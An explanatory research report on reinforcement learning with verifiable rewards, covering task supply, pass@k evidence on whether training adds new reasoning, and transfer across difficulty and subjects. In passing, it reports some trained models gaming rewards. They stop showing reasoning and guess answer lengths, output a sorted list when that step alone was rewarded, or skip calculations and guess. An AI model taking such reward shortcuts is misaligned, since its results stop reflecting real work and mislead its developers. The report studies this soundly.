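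Founders have some reason to stress quality, since they charge for it, but the researcher's account supports theirs. The structure of the industry is also consistent with what they say. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They believe that Anthropic was buying from more than a dozen, had built a platform to manage them, and made most of them follow a common technical format. OpenAI was building its own team of experts, which would also save it from paying the suppliers' margins.

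Money can relieve this kind of bottleneck, but slowly. A company can hire more reviewers and pay for a second solution to every task, but somebody still has to train those reviewers and check their work. Tasks are harder to buy in bulk than chips of a given model, which all work the same way, because ten thousand tasks from hundreds of contractors can each be wrong in a different way.

The supply of tasks seems to be growing quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interviewer says Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training, went from $1 billion to $2 billion in annualised revenue in about four months. Revenue can rise with prices as well as output, and Mercor sells other kinds of training data, so its revenue growth does not measure how many good tasks reached the market.

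China's six largest AI labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in November 2026 by EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The estimate covers data work in general and doesn't give a separate figure for environments. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that the United States should restrict such sales and calls high-quality data the scarcest ingredient of AI training.

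New tasks can be too expensive for smaller developers. A set of 10,000 would cost roughly 5 to 50 times as much as all of DeepMath-103K, even counting the GPU time used to build that dataset. A university group is therefore much more likely to train on filtered problems from public collections.

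## Does the training teach new reasoning or draw out what the model could already do?

RLVR reinforces only solutions that the model has produced itself. If it only makes those solutions more likely, training could make the model always solve problems that the base model solves occasionally, but adding more problems could not improve it further. If training can also enable the model to find new solutions, new problems could keep improving it for much longer.

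Researchers have tested this by giving models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, before and after training. In small open models, RLVR mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The model also becomes able to solve a few other problems, but it usually loses the ability to solve a larger number. Researchers still disagree, partly about what should count as "new" reasoning.

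### Measuring what a model can reach

These comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts on a problem is correct. If the model's pass rate on the problem is p, all k rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers don't know p exactly, so they sample n rollouts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k rollouts would include a correct one:

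pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of eight rollouts are correct, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of those choices contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The simpler formula, applied to the observed pass rate of 25%, gives 68%, and it underestimates pass@4 on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

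Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 70 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it has not learned to solve any problem that the base model couldn't solve, and it can no longer solve 30 problems that the base model could.

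### The evidence for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the trained versions of a wide range of open models solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics tests. They also tested coding models and a model that solves mathematics problems containing images. On Minerva, a set of university-level mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

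They also followed one GRPO run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
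| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

In two comparisons, the trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models had missed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and a version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of about 50 coding problems, a trained coding model solved one problem that its base model had missed, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

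Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. A model of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems than its base model does. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR falls short because the model explores too little, with almost everything it tries during training resembling what it would have written anyway.

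### Does longer training break through?

In 2025, a team led mainly by NVIDIA researchers argued in *ProRL* that, on the contrary, prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". They suspected that earlier runs had stopped too soon and had been limited to subjects such as mathematics, in which the base models were already well trained. Their run started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and also covered logic puzzles and other subjects. The drift penalty measures the model's distance from an earlier copy of itself, and they periodically reset that copy to keep the run going.

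Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested the released ProRL models with many more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want the claim to fail. This is how the second ProRL model compared with its base model on 3,404 questions:

| Solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other subjects |
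|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the base model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither model | 127 | 666 |

The trained model solved 48 questions that the original model did not, but failed 175 that the original model had solved. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL team's argument, but so were most of the losses.

Results varied widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the ProRL model both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, the first ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, so the training did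 expand what the model could solve there.

All eight trained models in the study lost more questions than they gained, although the differences were small for the two models with 14 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, once with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and once with supervised fine-tuning. With one attempt at each Minerva problem, the model trained with DAPO solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the untrained model 63.2%, and the model trained with DAPO 55.1%. Both methods used the same training problems, so the difference came from how the model learned from them.

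### Do lucky guesses flatter the base model?

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once if it gets a thousand attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k therefore gives base models too much credit. The paper proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and another language model approves the reasoning. On this measure, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

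They also explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and s the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are:

- sound rollouts: (1 − s) × (α − β) ÷ σ
- unsound rollouts: −s × (α − β) ÷ σ

σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and s is 0.25, a sound rollout has an average advantage of +1.31 and an unsound one −0.44. Training rewards the occasional lucky rollout but discourages unsound reasoning overall. If s is 0, however, the group contains no sound reasoning to encourage. The argument explains why sound reasoning becomes more common once the model produces some, and it leaves open whether training can produce a kind of reasoning the model has never tried.

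*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that the judge model used in CoT-Pass@K also approved the reasoning behind most wrong answers, so its approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. The average difference between CoT-Pass@K and ordinary pass@k fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 in a newer generation of models, so the stricter measure now adds little.

Checks by hand suggest that guessing explains only some of the correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the attempts that reached the correct answer on grade-school problems each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six, respectively. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) similarly found valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers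 in a random sample. Base models also overtook trained ones on coding tasks, where luck is much less likely to help because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

### Overtraining on solved problems

The total can fall despite real gains if losses outnumber them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for such gains by tracking individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes. Before training, the model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems, out of 976 in three other tests. After two passes, it solved 70 of the 265 at least once.

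Many of these successes could be luck, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a small chance of solving it. If training had not changed that chance, a single success would be equally likely to come before or after training, but five successes would all come after training only about 3% of the time. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had one success and only three had five or more.

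By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems, though again it solved only three of them five or more times. It could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems it could solve at the start, including 32 it had originally solved five or more times. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RLVR teaches new reasoning and that the losses mask it. Their counts support a small effect of this kind, but the clear losses outnumber the clear gains by about ten to one.

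They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated pass rate is 12.5%, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it narrows the range of solutions the model produces. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the same problems, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of contest problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

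To test the explanation, they trained a version only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would learn nothing from such a group, so they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the others. This penalty makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts. The training raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

Their full method also uses problems with one to three successes, at a lower weight. In a single training run, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the three larger tests, pass@256 ended within half a point of the base model's score. The method seems better at preventing losses than at adding new abilities, though it still raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points on those tests.

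*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a model can lose the ability to solve problems it rarely gets right. Few of the groups of answers sampled for such a problem contain a correct one for GRPO to learn from. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same parameters, so the rare correct solution can disappear before the model has produced it often enough for training to reinforce it.

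Yuan and colleagues' counts fit this account. The base model had solved 120 of the 152 lost problems fewer than five times in 256 attempts, although chance explains some of those losses. Zhou's numbers are harder to rely on. The paper reports an average of 201 lost problems in its whole diagnostic set but 654 among the rarely solved problems alone. Its scores for the base model and for one GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal place, even though the training setups differed.

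If this account is right, more rollouts per problem should reduce the losses. Yue and colleagues found that raising the number from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

### Longer solutions from more reliable steps

Making a model more reliable at steps it can already take can greatly increase how often it solves problems that need many steps. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it gets all five right 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. At 70% per step, it gets all five right 16.8% of the time. The model can then sometimes solve a problem it used to fail almost every time, without having learned any new steps.

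Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether training teaches new reasoning, using calculations in four artificial systems, including the moves of a Rubik's cube and the rotors of a simple cipher machine. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 single-step problems and tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. Before training, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average pass rate of about 60%.

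The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on the whole problem well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. This supports the idea that models produced longer solutions because they got better at the individual steps. But rewards were near zero when training on the single steps began, so some of the improvement may have come from learning an unfamiliar notation or answer format. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps that they had previously done well.

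This result is encouraging for scaling because a model might practise on short problems until it can learn from longer ones, then train on those. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need tens of billions of attempts to expect one success, which is more than any rollout budget allows. If it got each step right 90% of the time, it would succeed on about 12% of attempts. But Wang and colleagues tested no more than five steps, and only in systems with exact rules. In ordinary mathematics, the difficulty may lie in finding the right step to take.

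### Rising coverage in OLMo-2-1B

Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue instead, in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, that the training draws out what the model could already do. They tested 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, from step 200 to step 2,600 of its RLVR training. On grade-school mathematics, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already knew how to solve the problems.

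The rise in pass@256 that Bangera and Gupta measured is weak evidence either way on whether RLVR adds new reasoning. It would count as evidence for new reasoning by the standard of Yue and colleagues, who treated a fall in pass@256 as evidence against it. But the increase amounts to three of the 128 problems tested. The earliest version Bangera and Gupta tested had also already been through 200 steps of RLVR, so it cannot show what the model could do before training.

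They also planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one kind of mistake, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 stages, with no clear trend, and the results for two other kinds were similarly flat. Another probe, trained to tell early versions of the model from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

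This suggests that the later training changed how the model gives answers more than how it represents arithmetic errors. The test is narrow, because a model could learn a new way to solve problems without representing a planted mistake any differently. Wu and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on harder mathematics and found that it gained 83 problems and lost 104, much more turnover than the grade-school results would suggest.

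### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao, Li and colleagues, provides surprising evidence that RLVR draws out existing abilities. They found that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, could improve Qwen2.5-Math models on standard mathematics tests, but often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

A random reward contains no information about which rollout was correct, so it can't teach a model any mathematics. The training must have improved the Qwen models by increasing how often they did something they could already do. One candidate is presenting the answer properly. Yuan and colleagues found that, even without training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on every test when they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response. They interpret part of the gain from short RLVR runs as better instruction following. Another candidate is recall, since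 Qwen2.5 had seen many standard test questions during pretraining.

Random rewards also helped a Llama model on the problems with newly invented operations, so the contrast between model families is not absolute. Correct rewards do more than improve formatting or recall, since they helped on freshly generated arithmetic, where random rewards gave no reliable gain. That doesn't show that the untrained model couldn't have produced the solutions.

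An improvement in a Qwen model is thus poor evidence that the training problems taught it anything, unless the researchers also try random rewards and a second model family. Recall could also distort the pass@k comparisons, because a base model that remembers an answer gets credit for solving the problem, and its score then overstates what it can solve by reasoning. Yuan and colleagues used only a Qwen2.5 model for their main results, but Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover with Llama.

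### What counts as "new"?

Researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether RLVR creates new abilities. In the five-step example, the pass rate rises from 0.24% to 16.8%. Whether that is a new ability depends on the definition:

| Definition of a new ability | Does the example qualify? |
|---|---|
| The base model had no chance at all of producing the solution | No |
| The base model fails 128 times and the trained model succeeds | Probably, since the base model has a 73% chance of failing all 128 |
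| The base model fails 1,000 times and the trained model succeeds | Probably not, since the base model has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once |
| The pass rate rises from near zero to at least one in eight | Yes |
| The model represents the problem differently inside | Pass rates cannot settle this |

The first definition is too strict to be useful. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so by this standard no training could add anything. Yue and colleagues define reach by a practical number of attempts, usually between 128 and 1,024. Wang and colleagues use the jump to one in eight, so they can describe sharper steps as a new ability, whereas Bangera and Gupta use "sharpening" to mean that the model gained no new ability.

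Other disagreements are factual, and better experiments could resolve them. Researchers still dispute how many newly solved problems were solved by more than luck, how often a base model's rare successes rest on sound reasoning, and whether the losses are a necessary result of RLVR or come from training too long on easy problems. Yuan and colleagues' results support the last explanation, but they come from one model and one training set.

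None of these studies varies the number of training problems to see whether pass@k at large k rises, which would be the most informative test of scaling. They compare a model before and after training, or compare training methods. ProRL comes closest because it used a wider range of tasks. After training, its model could solve a few new puzzles, but it failed on a larger number of problems that it could solve before. The models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't establish the limit for much larger models.

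Practice on solvable problems can enable these small models to solve longer ones, so it is too strong to say that more problems cannot extend what they can do. But adding problems does not guarantee this improvement. The model must already be able to solve the new problems occasionally, and training must preserve the rare solutions it starts with.

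## Do the gains carry over to harder problems and other subjects?

If the gains from RLVR carry over, a developer needs far fewer problems than if it has to buy new ones for every subject and level of difficulty. In small open models, the gains usually carry over to new problems of the same kind. They can also extend to harder problems if the model could already solve a few of them. Results in other subjects vary widely. Training on mathematics alone has made some models better at coding and science and others worse in these subjects.

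Each of these claims needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves fresh problems of the same kind | Problems from the same source that appear in neither the RLVR set nor the pretraining text | The model may guess the answer or find a shortcut |
| It solves harder problems | Problems with more steps than those in training, scored separately by difficulty | Easy problems may account for a rise in the average |
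| It improves in other subjects | Tests in a subject left out of training, taken before and after under the same conditions | The untrained model may lose marks only for presenting answers badly |

### Fresh problems and shortcuts

Most mathematics tests check only the final answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used two puzzles for which a program can also check how the model reached its answer.

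In activity scheduling, the model receives a list of activities with start and finish times and must choose the largest set that do not overlap. The standard method is to sort the activities by finish time, then take each one that does not overlap with the last one taken. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, the model must pick the longest series of rising values from a list, skipping values where needed but keeping the rest in order. For 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the best choice is 335, 452 and 606, so the length is 3. Every problem had exactly one best selection, so Alam and Rastogi could score the size of the selection and the selection itself separately.

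They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on more than 1,500 problems of each type and tested it on lists of lengths that were not in the training data. The model attempted each test problem 256 times, and they recorded its most common answer.

On scheduling problems, Alam and Rastogi first rewarded the model only for giving the correct number of items in the schedule. The share of problems with the right number rose from about 24% to 68%. The share with the right selection of items rose from 0.4% to 34%, so the model was choosing better schedules as well as guessing their size. When they rewarded the exact selection instead, the share with the right selection reached 72%.

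The model still did not follow the standard method. Its responses often began with a list supposedly sorted by finish time, but even the best model got the order exactly right only about 2% of the time. A partly sorted list may often be enough to find the right activities. Rewarding the sorting step alone led the model to give the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

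On the increasing subsequences, the model was first rewarded only for giving the right number. After a few updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning and just stated a length. The lengths became more accurate, but it remained poor at finding the sequences themselves. Rewarding the exact selection raised the share of correct sequences from about 8% to 42%.

Alam and Rastogi could also predict the trained model's lengths from features of the list, which they take as a sign that it was using rules of thumb. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the missing reasoning and wrong sequences, because some of the features come from patience sorting, an exact method for solving the problem, and the models rewarded for correct sequences were equally predictable.

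### Harder problems

Whether RLVR helps with harder problems seems to depend on how often the model succeeds before training. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave Qwen2.5 models networks of ten yes-or-no variables, with all the probabilities linking them. The models had to calculate the probability of one variable in three situations:

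- **Association:** somebody has observed the value of another variable.
- **Intervention:** somebody has set another variable to a chosen value.
- **Counterfactual:** somebody has observed one value, and the question is what would have happened if another variable had been set differently.

The calculation takes more steps when more variables affect the answer. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning that trained the model to give only the answer, with no working.

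For models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, RLVR gave better results than fine-tuning on association and intervention questions, especially those that needed longer calculations. It also did better when these models were trained on one type of question and tested on another. For the model with 3 billion parameters, RLVR did worse than fine-tuning when the training and test questions were of the same type. Before training, this model tried to work through the calculations but rarely succeeded, and after RLVR it often skipped them and guessed.

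RLVR failed on counterfactual questions at every model size. These questions require a second copy of the network to represent the imagined case. In the responses the researchers read, no model tried this before or after training, so RLVR had almost nothing to reinforce. Explaining the method in the prompt made little difference.

The training questions in this study covered the full range of lengths, so the study does not show whether a model can solve problems harder than those it trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters entirely on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. They then trained the models with RLVR on problems from different ranges of difficulty,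 and counted a test solution as correct only if every step was right.

Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model had almost never solved. No choice of training problems raised pass@128 on the range already covered in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but can solve in several attempts, and retesting it periodically to find new ones as it improves. A developer who follows this advice may not need to buy problems at every level of difficulty, but the experiments used tiny models and very regular problems.

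Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, asked how much a model can learn from a small training set if the difficulty of the problems is well chosen. They generated problems about counting, graphs (networks of points and links) and movement on a grid, and rated each problem's difficulty by how many of ten existing models solved it. They trained Qwen3-4B on either easy problems or an equal mix of easy, medium and hard ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

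| Task and training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

The paper bases its claim that mixed difficulty can be up to five times as efficient on counting, where training on 100 mixed problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. In spatial reasoning, only 200 easy problems were needed to match 100 mixed ones, and on graphs the easy sets did better at every size. The test sets also contained a mix of difficulties, which favoured mixed training.

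Training on easy problems helped with harder ones in spatial reasoning. The test had 68 easy problems out of 200, so a model that solved 56.7% must have solved at least a third of the medium and hard ones. Accuracy also rose on questions about relative position, which the untrained model had done worse on. But in counting, models trained on easy problems still did badly on harder ones. On graphs, neither kind of training helped much beyond the easy problems, partly because the model often reached its 2,048-token limit before giving a readable answer.

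Each result comes from a single run, and on a test of 200 problems a difference of three or four points could easily be chance. Bauer and colleagues also kept the number of training steps fixed for each task, so the model trained on each problem a fifth as often with 500 problems as with 100. The lower scores from some larger sets may therefore be due to too little training.

### From mathematics to other subjects

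Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on mathematics alone, and its scores rose on all eight tests in other areas. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reported a new experiment that used the same mathematics problems with two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. The table shows percentages before and after RLVR.

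| Test | Qwen3-14B, Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, 2026 | Gemma-3-12B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| HEAD-QA (medicine) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
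| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The largest gain in the 2025 experiment, 55 points on ACPBench, probably comes mostly from how the researchers ran the test, since the same untrained model scored 54.3% on it in 2026. Without ACPBench, the average of the coding, science and medical scores in the 2025 experiment still rose substantially, from 36.6% to 46.2%.

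In the 2026 experiment, mathematics training also improved Qwen3-14B's performance in coding, science and planning, but by less than in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The model became worse at following instructions and on the truthfulness test. Gemma improved by only two points on MATH500 and got worse on most of the other tests in the table. The 2026 Qwen run may have produced smaller gains because its training was less effective, since it reached 33.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 55.7% for Huan and colleagues' model.

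A broader survey found little transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. Results outside the training subject varied widely, with one coding model losing more than 23 points and a mathematics model gaining 1.7.

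Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, coding, or subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither improved legal, financial or medical reasoning. Tan and colleagues' longer mathematics runs, however, barely changed coding scores.

### Training on several subjects

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in six areas: mathematics, coding, science, logic, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it). The team trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from each area separately, then on all 18,000 together.

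Scores in mathematics, coding and science improved even when the model trained on problems from another area. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when it trained on problems from the same area. Training on the mixed set matched or beat training on a single area on most tests, so the areas interfered little with each other.

The full Guru models also show what mathematics training leaves out. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the same Qwen2.5 base models but focused on mathematics:

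| Test | Guru-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Guru-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 89.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 40.8 | 37.6 | 50.6 | 55.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 82.6 | 67.4 | 90.9 | 84.3 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | 45.2 | 0.5 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Average of 17 tests | 43.3 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 47.5 |

Guru's advantage is greatest on tasks that resemble its training problems, such as zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues. The larger mathematics model is better than Guru at science. The two projects also used different training recipes, so subject coverage does not explain every difference.

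Training on harder problems in one subject can reduce transfer to others, which is a drawback if the developer wants a model for general use. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### Does RLVR forget less than imitation?

Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B to imitate mathematics solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. This version scored 85.0% on MATH500, close to the RLVR version's score, but its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% and its HaluEval score from 35.7% to 2.3%. Imitation also caused large drops in scores in the 2026 experiment, although Qwen scored higher on GPQA-Diamond after imitation (56.1%) than after RLVR on mathematics (47.3%).

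In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RLVR preserves more old abilities than supervised fine-tuning, even when both perform equally well on the new task. They attribute this to RLVR moving the model less far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. One form of KL divergence is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's outputs.

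Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 60% of rollouts and by method B in 30%, and fails in the other 10%. RLVR can remove the failures while keeping A and B in the same proportion, which gives a divergence from the original model of ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.11. Training the model to imitate a teacher that always uses B gives a divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.3), or 1.20. Both trained models always solve the problem, but the divergence from imitation is about eleven times as large.

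Imitation can also generalise well when training runs for longer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer in Qwen3-14B-Base after one pass through 20,480 long mathematics solutions. After eight passes, the model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in coding, from 44.1% to 63.3% in science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in instruction following. Scores on several tests fell before recovering, so a short run could make imitation look worse than it is. The longer training also made the model more likely to help with harmful requests.

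Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that many comparisons of RLVR with imitation give imitation much less data. For example, GRPO may use eight rollouts per problem while the imitating model sees one solution. When they gave both methods about 138,000 rollouts, imitation matched RLVR outside mathematics, and imitating the best mixture of solutions beat it. But 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RLVR, so the developer would still need the original problems to train that model.

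### Why the results conflict

Pretraining explains part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, coding and science improve easily because Qwen2.5's pretraining data included so much of them. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on any of its subjects raised MATH500 scores by about 20 points, while logic and puzzle scores each improved mainly from training on that same subject.

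Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by varying how often their small models saw word problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These pretraining problems had only two operations each. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RLVR failed in the second setting, even though half of the RLVR problems came from it. When they made up 1%, RLVR succeeded on problems with up to 20 operations. A subject that is almost absent from pretraining may therefore need more ordinary text before RLVR problems become useful.

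Heavy earlier training on a subject may also limit how much further training on it helps with other subjects. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared how problems from different subjects changed a model's parameters. Updates from mathematics and coding tended to slightly oppose those from other subjects, which the paper attributes to Qwen3's heavy earlier training in mathematics and coding. By contrast, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics was the most useful of four subjects to train on. It calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies, which improved in nine of twelve pairings of training and test subjects.

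Answer format can make transfer look larger than it is. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, mathematics-only RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve general tests from 33.8% to 43.8%. Three tests account for about eight of those ten points. One of them, MMLU-Pro, rose from 9.2% to 45.7%, and the starting score is so low that the model was probably failing to give answers in a readable form before training. The smaller gains Liang and colleagues saw on broad tests after training on MATH may have a similar cause. Hu and colleagues started their own training runs from a model that could already reason at length, which left less room for gains from better formatting.

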